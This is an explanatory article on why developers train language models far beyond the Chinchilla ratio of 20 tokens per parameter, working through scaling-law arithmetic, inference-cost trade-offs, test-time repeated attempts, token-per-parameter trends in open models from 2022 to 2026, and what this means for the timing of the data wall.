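# Overtraining beyond the Chinchilla ratio and the timing of the data wall

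## Tokens, parameters and the 20-to-1 rule

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Before training one, a developer has to decide how big to make the network and how much text to train it on. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out the best balance for a fixed amount of training computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put it at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the network. The ratio is named after Chinchilla, the model the team built to test the result.

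Developers then moved far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected 257 models whose reports give both parameter and token counts. Among those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median had 1,040 tokens per parameter, 52 times the Chinchilla ratio. Over the same years, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that training would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. An industry facing a shortage does not usually use the scarce material so freely. Some observers conclude that developers are bringing the shortage forward, others that text was never scarce, and others that only good text was scarce. Weighing these views requires the arithmetic that relates text to model size and computing power.

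### Counting text, size and compute

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. In English, one token corresponds to about 0.8 words, or roughly four bytes of plain text. The number of training tokens, usually written D, includes every token the model processes, even repeats. A pass is one full reading of a dataset. Unique tokens are counted once however many passes the developer makes, so D can be much larger than the number of unique tokens. If developers had made four passes over everything, the median of 1,040 tokens per parameter that Huang and colleagues report would still mean at least 260 unique tokens per parameter.

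N is the number of parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, called the active parameters, so its ratio of tokens to parameters depends on whether N counts total or active parameters. The models in this section, including those behind the median of 1,040, are dense, so the two counts are the same.

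Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Passing one token forward through a dense network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Inference, which is running the finished model, needs only this forward step and so costs about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward step that works out how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost of the forward one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added the two together to get 6N operations per training token, hence

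C = 6ND

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with the others around it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it came within 10% of a detailed count for six models.

### The Chinchilla study

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that developers should use most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and DeepMind the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 300 billion tokens each, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

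Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of this advice to a flaw in method. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during a run, and much of the improvement comes as the rate falls. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models, regardless of run length. It took measurements from partway through long runs, before the rate had fallen, and used them as the results of short runs, which made short runs look worse than they were.

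The new study matched the schedule to the length of each run. The team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They took a range of model sizes, trained each for four different lengths, and recorded which size had the best result at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large gets too little text, so the results form a valley, and its floor marks the best size.
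- They fitted a formula to the final results of all the runs.

In all three methods, the best model size and amount of training text grow in nearly equal proportion as the compute budget rises. By the first method's estimates, a model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion should get 205 billion, and one with 1 trillion should get 21.2 trillion. The 20-to-1 rule comes from these estimates, which all work out to about 20 tokens per parameter.

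DeepMind tested its findings at scale with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. By the 6ND formula, training took 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which the study treats as the same compute budget. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a broad set of exams, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also needed a quarter of the computation to run, about 140 billion operations per token instead of 560 billion.

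The comparison is imperfect. The team had also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had some test material in its training data. There were also only two runs at this scale. But the team trained another two models at 10²¹ operations, one of the size the 2020 formula recommends and a smaller one of the size its own method recommends, and the smaller one again did better.

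### Where the 20 comes from

The formula from the third method is the one that most later work builds on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that came next, taken over many tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set how large these penalties are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

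With C fixed, D must equal C/6N, and any increase in size takes away text. The size penalty falls and the text penalty rises. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the point where the two effects cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are about equal, this condition fixes the ratio D/N whatever the budget, and that is why a single number can serve as a rule at all. The number itself depends on the four constants, and here the original paper had a problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the constants published in 2022 imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods and Chinchilla itself point to 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The refitted law is

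L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and its best ratio is around 20, so the correction rescued the rule.

Under the refitted law, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its text penalty is 0.13, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little training text. For Chinchilla, both penalties are close to 0.08.

A model keeps learning past 20 tokens per parameter, because the text penalty keeps shrinking as D grows and never reaches zero. Under the law, training Chinchilla on 14 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion would lower its predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.931. That run would take ten times the compute, and a larger model trained with the same compute at about 20 tokens per parameter would do slightly better, with a predicted loss of 1.921. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule gives the lowest loss for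 a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

### How exact the number is

The 20-to-1 rule is not very exact, though it has held up better than its original constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 Chinchilla paper are ambiguous, by up to 15.2% for some models. They repeated the fit under three readings of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the ratio to between 4 and 40.

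The fixed-budget method also has a weakness, because it finds the lowest point of each valley by fitting a symmetrical curve, and the valleys are usually lopsided. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate that the method, applied to Meta's published data for Llama 3, overstates the best amount of text by about 60%. The error would waste only 6.5% of the training budget, because the valley is fairly flat near its lowest point.

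The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the tokenizer. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained models with tokens of many different lengths and found that the best ratio stays constant when text is measured in bytes, at about 60 bytes per parameter. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token on English, which gives about 13 tokens per parameter. The scaling-law constants are also uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found alternative constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's. When these fits were extrapolated to much larger runs, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

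So any loss figure calculated from the law, including those above, is an illustration rather than a measurement. The uncertainty about the best ratio is small compared with the gap to be explained. Even if the best ratio were 70 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter would be at about 15 times that ratio.

### Overtraining and the text it needs

A model is Chinchilla-optimal, or compute-optimal, if its developer split the training budget between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. Overtraining means using more tokens per parameter than that. It is unrelated to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The overtraining factor is the number of tokens per parameter divided by 20. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the same scale but cautions that the optimum for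 newer models and datasets may not be 20. Undertraining means using fewer tokens per parameter than the optimum, as in Gopher and GPT-3. It requires less text, but the resulting model is larger and costs more to run.

How much more text does overtraining take? Let r be the number of tokens per parameter, so that N = D/r. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore

D = √(rC/6)

Villalobos and colleagues use this formula, with r at 20, to turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of text. At a constant ratio, using 100 times the compute takes 10 times the text. At constant compute, multiplying the ratio by k multiplies the text by only √k, because the model also shrinks by √k. Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore takes about 2.2 times the text.

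The table applies this to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The losses come from the refitted law.

| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining factor | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 310 billion | 0.31 trillion | 1.996 |
| 20 | 1 | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 100 | 5 | 31 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.982 |
| 200 | 10 | 22 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.989 |
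| 2,000 | 100 | 6.9 billion | 13.9 trillion | 2.032 |

The differences in loss look tiny because no model can get below 1.817, but they are larger in terms of compute. By the same law, a developer using the optimal split could match the model overtrained by a factor of 10 with about 60% of the compute, and the model overtrained by a factor of 100 with about 17%. In return, the overtrained models have about a third and a tenth as many parameters as an optimal model with the same compute budget, and inference costs fall in proportion.

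The square root applies only while the training budget stays the same. A developer who keeps the model size and trains for longer needs k times as much text and compute. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times what the 20-to-1 rule prescribes for a model of that size. An optimal model with the same training budget would have used only about 10 times less text than Llama 3 did.

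Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text more than once, so it is not a count of unique tokens. The data wall, or text exhaustion, is the point at which the largest training dataset would equal this stock. Since C = 6D²/r, a developer who overtrains by a factor of k would reach a stock of a given size with 1/k of the compute. Overtraining therefore brings the wall closer only if the overtrained model also has the largest dataset.

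## Why heavy use of a model favours training it on more text

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, and the Chinchilla rule counts only the cost of training. When Meta released the first LLaMA models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLaMA* that the preferred model for a given level of quality is the one that is fastest to run, not to train. A large model may reach that quality with less training compute, but a smaller one trained for longer will be cheaper in the end.

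Their example was a model with 10 billion parameters, for which the Chinchilla study recommends about 200 billion tokens. The Meta team found that its own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. Meta trained the smallest model in the family, with 6.7 billion parameters, on 149 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 65.2 billion, on 21. It overtrained the small models and kept the largest close to the Chinchilla ratio. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single graphics chip. A small model may be the only kind that users with one such chip can run.

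### How far a model can shrink

In 2023 Harm de Vries's *Go smol or go home* used the Chinchilla loss formula to calculate how much more text and compute a smaller model needs to match the loss of a compute-optimal one. Touvron and colleagues had not calculated how much smaller a model should be or how much longer it should train. When the model shrinks, the size penalty A/N^α rises, so the text penalty B/D^β must fall by the same amount to keep the loss unchanged. Solving for D gives the text required, and comparing the new product of N and D with the original gives the extra training compute. For a given fractional cut in size, the percentage increases in text and compute are the same for every compute budget.

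De Vries used the constants from the 2022 paper, with slightly adjusted exponents. After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected those constants, the blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation and found that shrinking a model takes more extra compute than De Vries had estimated.

| Size relative to the compute-optimal model | Training compute, de Vries | Training compute, corrected constants | Training text, corrected constants |
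|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.03 times | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.26 times | 2.5 times |
| 30% | about 2 times | 2.66 times | 8.9 times |
| 25% | 2.9 times | 4.62 times | 18.5 times |

The first cuts in model size require little extra compute because loss changes slowly near the optimum. Later cuts require much more because additional text does not reduce the size penalty. A network whose size penalty alone equals the original model's whole avoidable loss cannot match that model with any amount of text. Under the corrected law, this limit is at about 15% of the original size. Even at 20%, a developer would need 15 times the compute and 77 times the text.

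De Vries put the practical limit at around 30% of the optimal model size, and called this the critical model size. He meant a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold, and he warned that the Chinchilla runs did not include small models trained for very long. He estimated that the smallest LLaMA model was 57% of the optimal size and took about 13% more compute than the optimum, so Meta could have trained a much smaller model for longer before reaching the limit.

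Training a larger model can also reduce the amount of text needed. Educating Silicon calculates that an undertrained model of twice the optimal size needs only 57% as much text and 15% more training compute, but each later use takes about twice as much compute.

Whether a smaller model is worth its extra training depends on how much people use it. Halving the size adds 26% to the original training compute of 6ND and saves N operations on each inference token. The savings offset the extra training once the number of inference tokens reaches about 1.6 times the number of training tokens in the original plan. For a 30-billion-parameter model that would otherwise train on 600 billion tokens, the half-size version uses less compute overall after a little under a trillion inference tokens.

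### Adding training and inference together

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the best size directly. Instead of fixing the compute, as the Chinchilla study did, they fixed the loss at some value ℓ and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's lifetime:

minimise 6N·D_train + 2N·D_inference, subject to L(N, D_train) = ℓ

D_inference includes both the tokens that users send and those that the model generates. The problem has no general solution in closed form, so the team solved it numerically. Its optimum does have to satisfy a simple condition, though:

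αA/N^α = (βB/D_train^β) × (1 + D_inference/(3·D_train))

Without inference, the last bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. Each inference token counts for a third of a training token because it takes 2N operations instead of 6N. If people use the model little, the bracket stays close to 1 and the Chinchilla answer hardly changes. With heavy use the bracket grows, and the best model is smaller and trains on more text, which gives it a larger size penalty and a smaller text penalty.

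In one case, Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects 10 trillion inference tokens. They recommend training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text as the compute-optimal model, which saves 28% of total compute. They calculate the compute-optimal amount of text using constants close to the original 2022 ones, which at this size imply 1.56 trillion tokens, or 52 per parameter. A 20-to-1 ratio would give the 30-billion-parameter model 600 billion tokens.

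| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 326 |
| Training operations | 2.81 × 10²³ | 3.62 × 10²³ |
| Inference operations | 6.00 × 10²³ | 2.72 × 10²³ |
| Total operations | 8.81 × 10²³ | 6.34 × 10²³ |

The developer spends 29% more on training and 55% less on inference. Starting from 600 billion tokens and applying the same multipliers would give a saving of 42%, not 28%.

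The refitted law strengthens the case for a smaller model. Under it, the 30-billion-parameter model trains on 576 billion tokens. For 10 trillion inference tokens, the model of equal quality that needs the least total compute has about 11.6 billion parameters and trains on about 2.45 trillion tokens, 4.25 times as many. It uses 43% less total compute than the larger model. The saving is greater than under the original law because inference accounts for a larger share of the total.

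The calculation assumes that a developer can predict demand before training begins, and that people would send the same requests to a small model as to a large one of equal quality. Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model might attract more use because it responds faster. A developer who expects to replace a model early, or who doubts that many people will use it, should plan for fewer inference tokens and overtrain less. The calculation also assumes that the loss formula holds at hundreds of tokens per parameter, and Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test this.

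The formula's most important assumption for the data wall is that the developer is "data rich" but "compute constrained". It counts the compute needed to process each training token, but not the price of obtaining the text. The formula therefore explains why a developer with enough text would overtrain. If new text were expensive or had run out, the best model would be larger, because buying more text to train a smaller one would use up some of the saving on inference.

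### Real prices and idle hardware

Counting operations understates the case for small models, because an operation usually costs more in inference than in training. In training, a chip processes many tokens at once and typically achieves 40 to 60% of its maximum speed. It can process a user's prompt almost as efficiently, because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the parameters from memory again for each one. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, and the chip can fall to about 1% of its maximum speed.

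Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation in dollars. They assumed 50% utilisation for training and processing prompts, 1% utilisation for generating text, and an average request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens. They also assumed a cheaper chip for inference, with the parameters stored at lower precision to double the chip's speed. On these assumptions, a generated token costs about six times as much as a training token, although it requires a third as many operations.

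The effect on the best model is large. For the same quality as before, but with about 5 trillion inference tokens, the three ways of counting give very different models:

| What the developer minimises | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 |
| Training and inference compute | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 199 |
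| Training and inference cost in dollars | 8.58 billion | 12.1 trillion | 1,410 |

The cheapest model is trained on nearly eight times as much text as the compute-optimal one and cuts the total bill from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. Prices matter even when operation counts barely differ. Serving 2 trillion tokens with a Chinchilla-style model of 70 billion parameters takes only 1.3% more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model.

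A utilisation of 1% is probably too low for a busy provider today. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each step of generation reads 500 gigabytes of parameters, which takes just under a millisecond whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred. Each user's share of the reading time therefore falls as the provider serves more users at once. For requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, adding users keeps helping up to about 870, when arithmetic becomes the limit instead of memory. At that point about a third of the memory traffic is the stored context of the users' conversations, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of parameters.

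Both effects reduce the advantage of very small models, so the best choice for most large providers in this example is probably between 8.58 and 16.4 billion parameters. A model in that range would still be trained at at least ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

### Several attempts at each question

Sardana and colleagues hold quality fixed and treat inference purely as a cost. But developers can also use inference to improve results, for instance by letting a model attempt a question many times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) include repeated attempts in their Train-to-Test scaling laws, which are used to choose the model size, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together.

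If one pass through the model costs 2N operations per token, k separate answers cost 2Nk. With a fixed inference budget C_inf, the number of attempts is

k = C_inf/2N

so smaller models get more of them. With the budget of 2 billion operations per token that the team used in most of its tests, a model with 901 million parameters gets one attempt and a model with 37 million gets 27.

The measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, then

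pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model that is right only 5% of the time has a 75% chance of finding the answer in 27 attempts. This measure assumes that something can pick out the correct answer, which is realistic for computer code with automatic tests but much less so for an essay or medical advice.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their laws to 106 checkpoints, or saved models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters and roughly 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. Of these, 85 came from an earlier scaling study. The team trained the other 21 itself, because the existing models had not been overtrained as heavily as is optimal under its laws. It tested the checkpoints on eight tasks. Four were existing benchmarks, one on predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and three on science questions (ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA). The other four were sets of 1,000 short questions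 that the team generated with larger models, on factual recall, arithmetic, everyday causes and effects, and spatial reasoning.

The team fitted the results in two ways. The first adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures loss on the task after k attempts. Because k equals C_inf/2N, a larger model has a smaller penalty for size but gets fewer attempts, which increases the other penalty and moves the optimum towards smaller models. The second approach predicts pass@k itself. Putting a model's average accuracy into the pass@k formula would exaggerate the benefit of repetition, because more attempts do little for questions the model can hardly ever answer. The team therefore modelled how difficulty varies between questions, using a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) whose shape depends on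 the model's loss.

Both approaches recommend models far smaller and far more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule does, and the second goes further. To check that this recommendation was not an artifact of the formulas, the team refitted them to the 85 existing checkpoints and predicted the results of the 21 new ones. The first approach was off by 2.8% on average and the second by 8.4%, and both somewhat overestimated how well overtrained models would perform.

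The team also compared models directly, at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations and with equal inference budgets. The best overtrained model scored higher than the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best conventional model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. By the 6ND formula, the smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21.

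This is the cleanest of the eight comparisons. On the other tasks, the conventional models had 5 to 12 tokens per parameter by the same formula, so they were undertrained by the 20-to-1 rule. On the three sets of science questions, no model in the comparison scored above 1.4%.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on the science questions in two ways, training either on questions and answers together or on the answers alone. On SciQ, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% against 29.0% with the first method, and 66.8% against 57.6% with the second. The recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly, consistent with earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but stayed well above the Chinchilla ratio.

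All the models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters. The team extends its forecasts to training runs of 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times its largest experiment. The experiments are good evidence that repeated attempts favour smaller models, but weak evidence about how many tokens per parameter a commercial model should have. Many current systems also use their extra computation for one long chain of reasoning instead of many separate answers, and the laws do not cover that case.

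### How fast inference is growing

Long reasoning still adds to inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models. Developers can use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, or let the model generate more tokens per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require far more tokens per answer, and so higher running costs.

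The 10 trillion inference tokens in the example from Sardana and colleagues once looked like heavy use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's output at around 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 100 days. By the third quarter of 2025, Google's own models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute, or 10 trillion a day, for outside software connected directly to them, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that a year later the rate was nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40% in three months. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens take a little over five hours.

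In May 2026 Epoch AI cited a total of 1.2 billion tokens a second across all of Google's platforms, including its own products, and an estimate of about 5 billion a second for all providers worldwide. Both had been growing about tenfold a year, faster than the 4.6-fold rise in Google's traffic from outside software.

These totals overstate the demand on any one model. They combine models of many sizes, and most of the tokens are probably input, which is cheaper to process than output. To estimate Google's output, Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for every output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens a second.

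Supply is growing more slowly than demand. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4 times a year. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times over the previous year. If demand keeps outrunning supply, inference will become more expensive, which strengthens the case for small models. But higher prices would also limit use, which would weaken it.

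In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimated how much text a model should be trained on, given how much it will be used. He started from the rule of thumb that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. He therefore assumed that a developer spends about the same on initial training, reinforcement learning and inference. After allowing for the lower efficiency of generating text, he concluded that a model should train on about as many tokens as it will later process for users.

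The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* flashcards work through Pope's guess that a leading model handles 50 million tokens a second and stays in use for two months, which comes to roughly 200 trillion tokens. He also guessed that the model has 100 billion active parameters, for which the Chinchilla rule recommends 2 trillion training tokens. The ratio of these two token counts gives an overtraining factor of 100. Pope said this was guesswork, since developers publish neither their traffic nor their current scaling laws.

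The refitted Chinchilla law gives a lower figure from the same guesses. If an inference token costs as much as a training token, as in Pope's final version, a model with 100 billion active parameters that serves 200 trillion tokens should train on about 70 trillion. Adding an equal amount for reinforcement learning raises this to about 110 trillion. The overtraining factor is therefore between 35 and 55, although the law was fitted to dense models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. Even 70 trillion tokens would be almost a quarter of the effective stock of public human text that Epoch AI estimated for 2024.

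## How far tokens per parameter rose from 2022 to 2026

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter in 2022. By 2026 developers were training some of the largest open models on about 700 tokens per active parameter, and several smaller ones on more than 2,000. Nearly all the available figures are for open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose token counts for their leading closed models, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratios.

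The table lists 14 models in rough order of release. Eight of them, from DeepSeek-V3 onwards, are mixture-of-experts models, so their two ratios differ.

| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 | 21 |
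| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 109 | 17 | about 40 | 367 | 2,353 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 16 | 484 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 38 | 713 |
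| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 113 | 2,462 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | not disclosed | not disclosed | unknown | unknown |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 2026 | 32.1 | 3.83 | 10.5 | 327 | 2,742 |

Most of the figures come from the developers' documents, including Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and, for a Japanese project, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The figures for Llama 4 Scout are Meta's, as reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Those for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V3 come from Epoch AI's dataset, which was compiled from developers' papers. Those for Kimi K2 come from Tramel's list of open models, which quotes the report by the model's developer, Moonshot.

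### How comparable the counts are

Tokenizers differ in how much text they pack into a token. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the Motif 3 model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with its own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. Any other tokenizer in the comparison would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, raising the model's ratio of tokens to parameters by at least 20%.

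Developers also differ in which training stages they include in their token counts. The 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5 include a second stage, which taught the model to handle long documents and agentic tasks. The main stage alone used 27 trillion, or 675 per active parameter, almost the same ratio as DeepSeek-V4 Pro's. Sources also disagree about Llama 2's training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion tokens and Epoch AI's dataset gives 2 trillion, so the ratio for Llama 2 7B is either 257 or 286.

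For small models, the ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training its smallest model on 5.03 trillion tokens before the later stages. That is about 5,700 tokens per parameter if only the 0.88 billion parameters in the main body of the network are counted, or about 4,700 if the total of 1.08 billion is used, which includes the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

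These discrepancies are all below about 25%, which is small compared with a rise of more than thirtyfold. Scout is harder to compare because Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes the model's 40 trillion tokens as multimodal data, so an unknown share represents images rather than text.

The token counts in the table include repeats. Epoch AI estimates that Meta made an average of 1.09 passes over the training text for LLaMA-65B. Tramel quotes the Allen Institute for AI as reporting 1.5 passes for OLMo 2 32B, so its 6 trillion training tokens include only about 4 trillion unique ones. Many developers do not state how many passes they made.

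### Epoch AI's estimate of the trend

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman estimated that training tokens per active parameter had grown by a factor of 3.1 per year in open-weight models since 2022, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They also found that recent models had an overtraining factor of 20, meaning 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, or 400 tokens per parameter.

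Epoch AI's dataset contains 37 models from March 2022 to July 2025 and gives ratios for 33 of them. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those ratios against release date gives growth by a factor of about 3.05 a year, which closely matches the published result. But release date accounts for only about half of the variation, and the 95% interval for the annual growth factor runs from about 2 to 4.7. In 2023 alone, the ratios ranged from 11 for InCoder, a code-writing model, to 475 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-8B.

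Two models from the summer of 2022, BLOOM and GLM-130B, have a large effect on the slope because they had only about 2 and 3 tokens per parameter. Without them, the growth rate falls to about 2.4 times a year. Keeping them but counting total parameters instead of active ones gives about 2.3. Some of the ratios are also estimates. Tramel lists the token counts of Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 as undisclosed, but Epoch AI's dataset gives 6.2 trillion and 29 trillion. The ratio almost certainly rose quickly, but quite possibly at a rate nearer 2 than 3 times a year.

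Extended to June 2026, the trend line reaches about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. Newer models fall on both sides of it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has about half as many tokens per active parameter, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash has nearly twice as many as the trend line.

Comparing flagship models (the largest of each generation) from the same developer suggests slower growth in two cases out of three:

- DeepSeek went from 400 tokens per active parameter with V3 to 673 with V4 Pro, a 1.7-fold increase in about a year and a half. At 3.1 times a year, the increase would have been more than fivefold.
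- Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, by Tramel's figures. That is 719 per active parameter, so the ratio did not rise at all with GLM-5.
- Moonshot roughly doubled the ratio of Kimi K2 within months. It made Kimi K2.5 by training the same network on about 15 trillion more tokens, although these were a mixture of text and images.

### More text or fewer parameters

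A ratio can rise because the developer uses more text or because the model is smaller, and only the first requires new text. The two effects multiply:

rise in ratio = (new tokens / old tokens) × (old parameters / new parameters)

From Chinchilla to DeepSeek-V4 Pro, training tokens rose from 1.4 trillion to 33 trillion, a factor of 23.6, while active parameters fell from 70 billion to 49 billion, a factor of 1.4. Multiplied, these give the 34-fold rise in tokens per active parameter. Results for other models vary widely.

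| Model, compared with Chinchilla | Rise in tokens per active parameter | Factor from text | Factor from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.9 | 11.1 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5 | 36 | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 34 | 23.6 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 123 | 22.9 | 5.4 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 137 | 7.5 | 18.3 |

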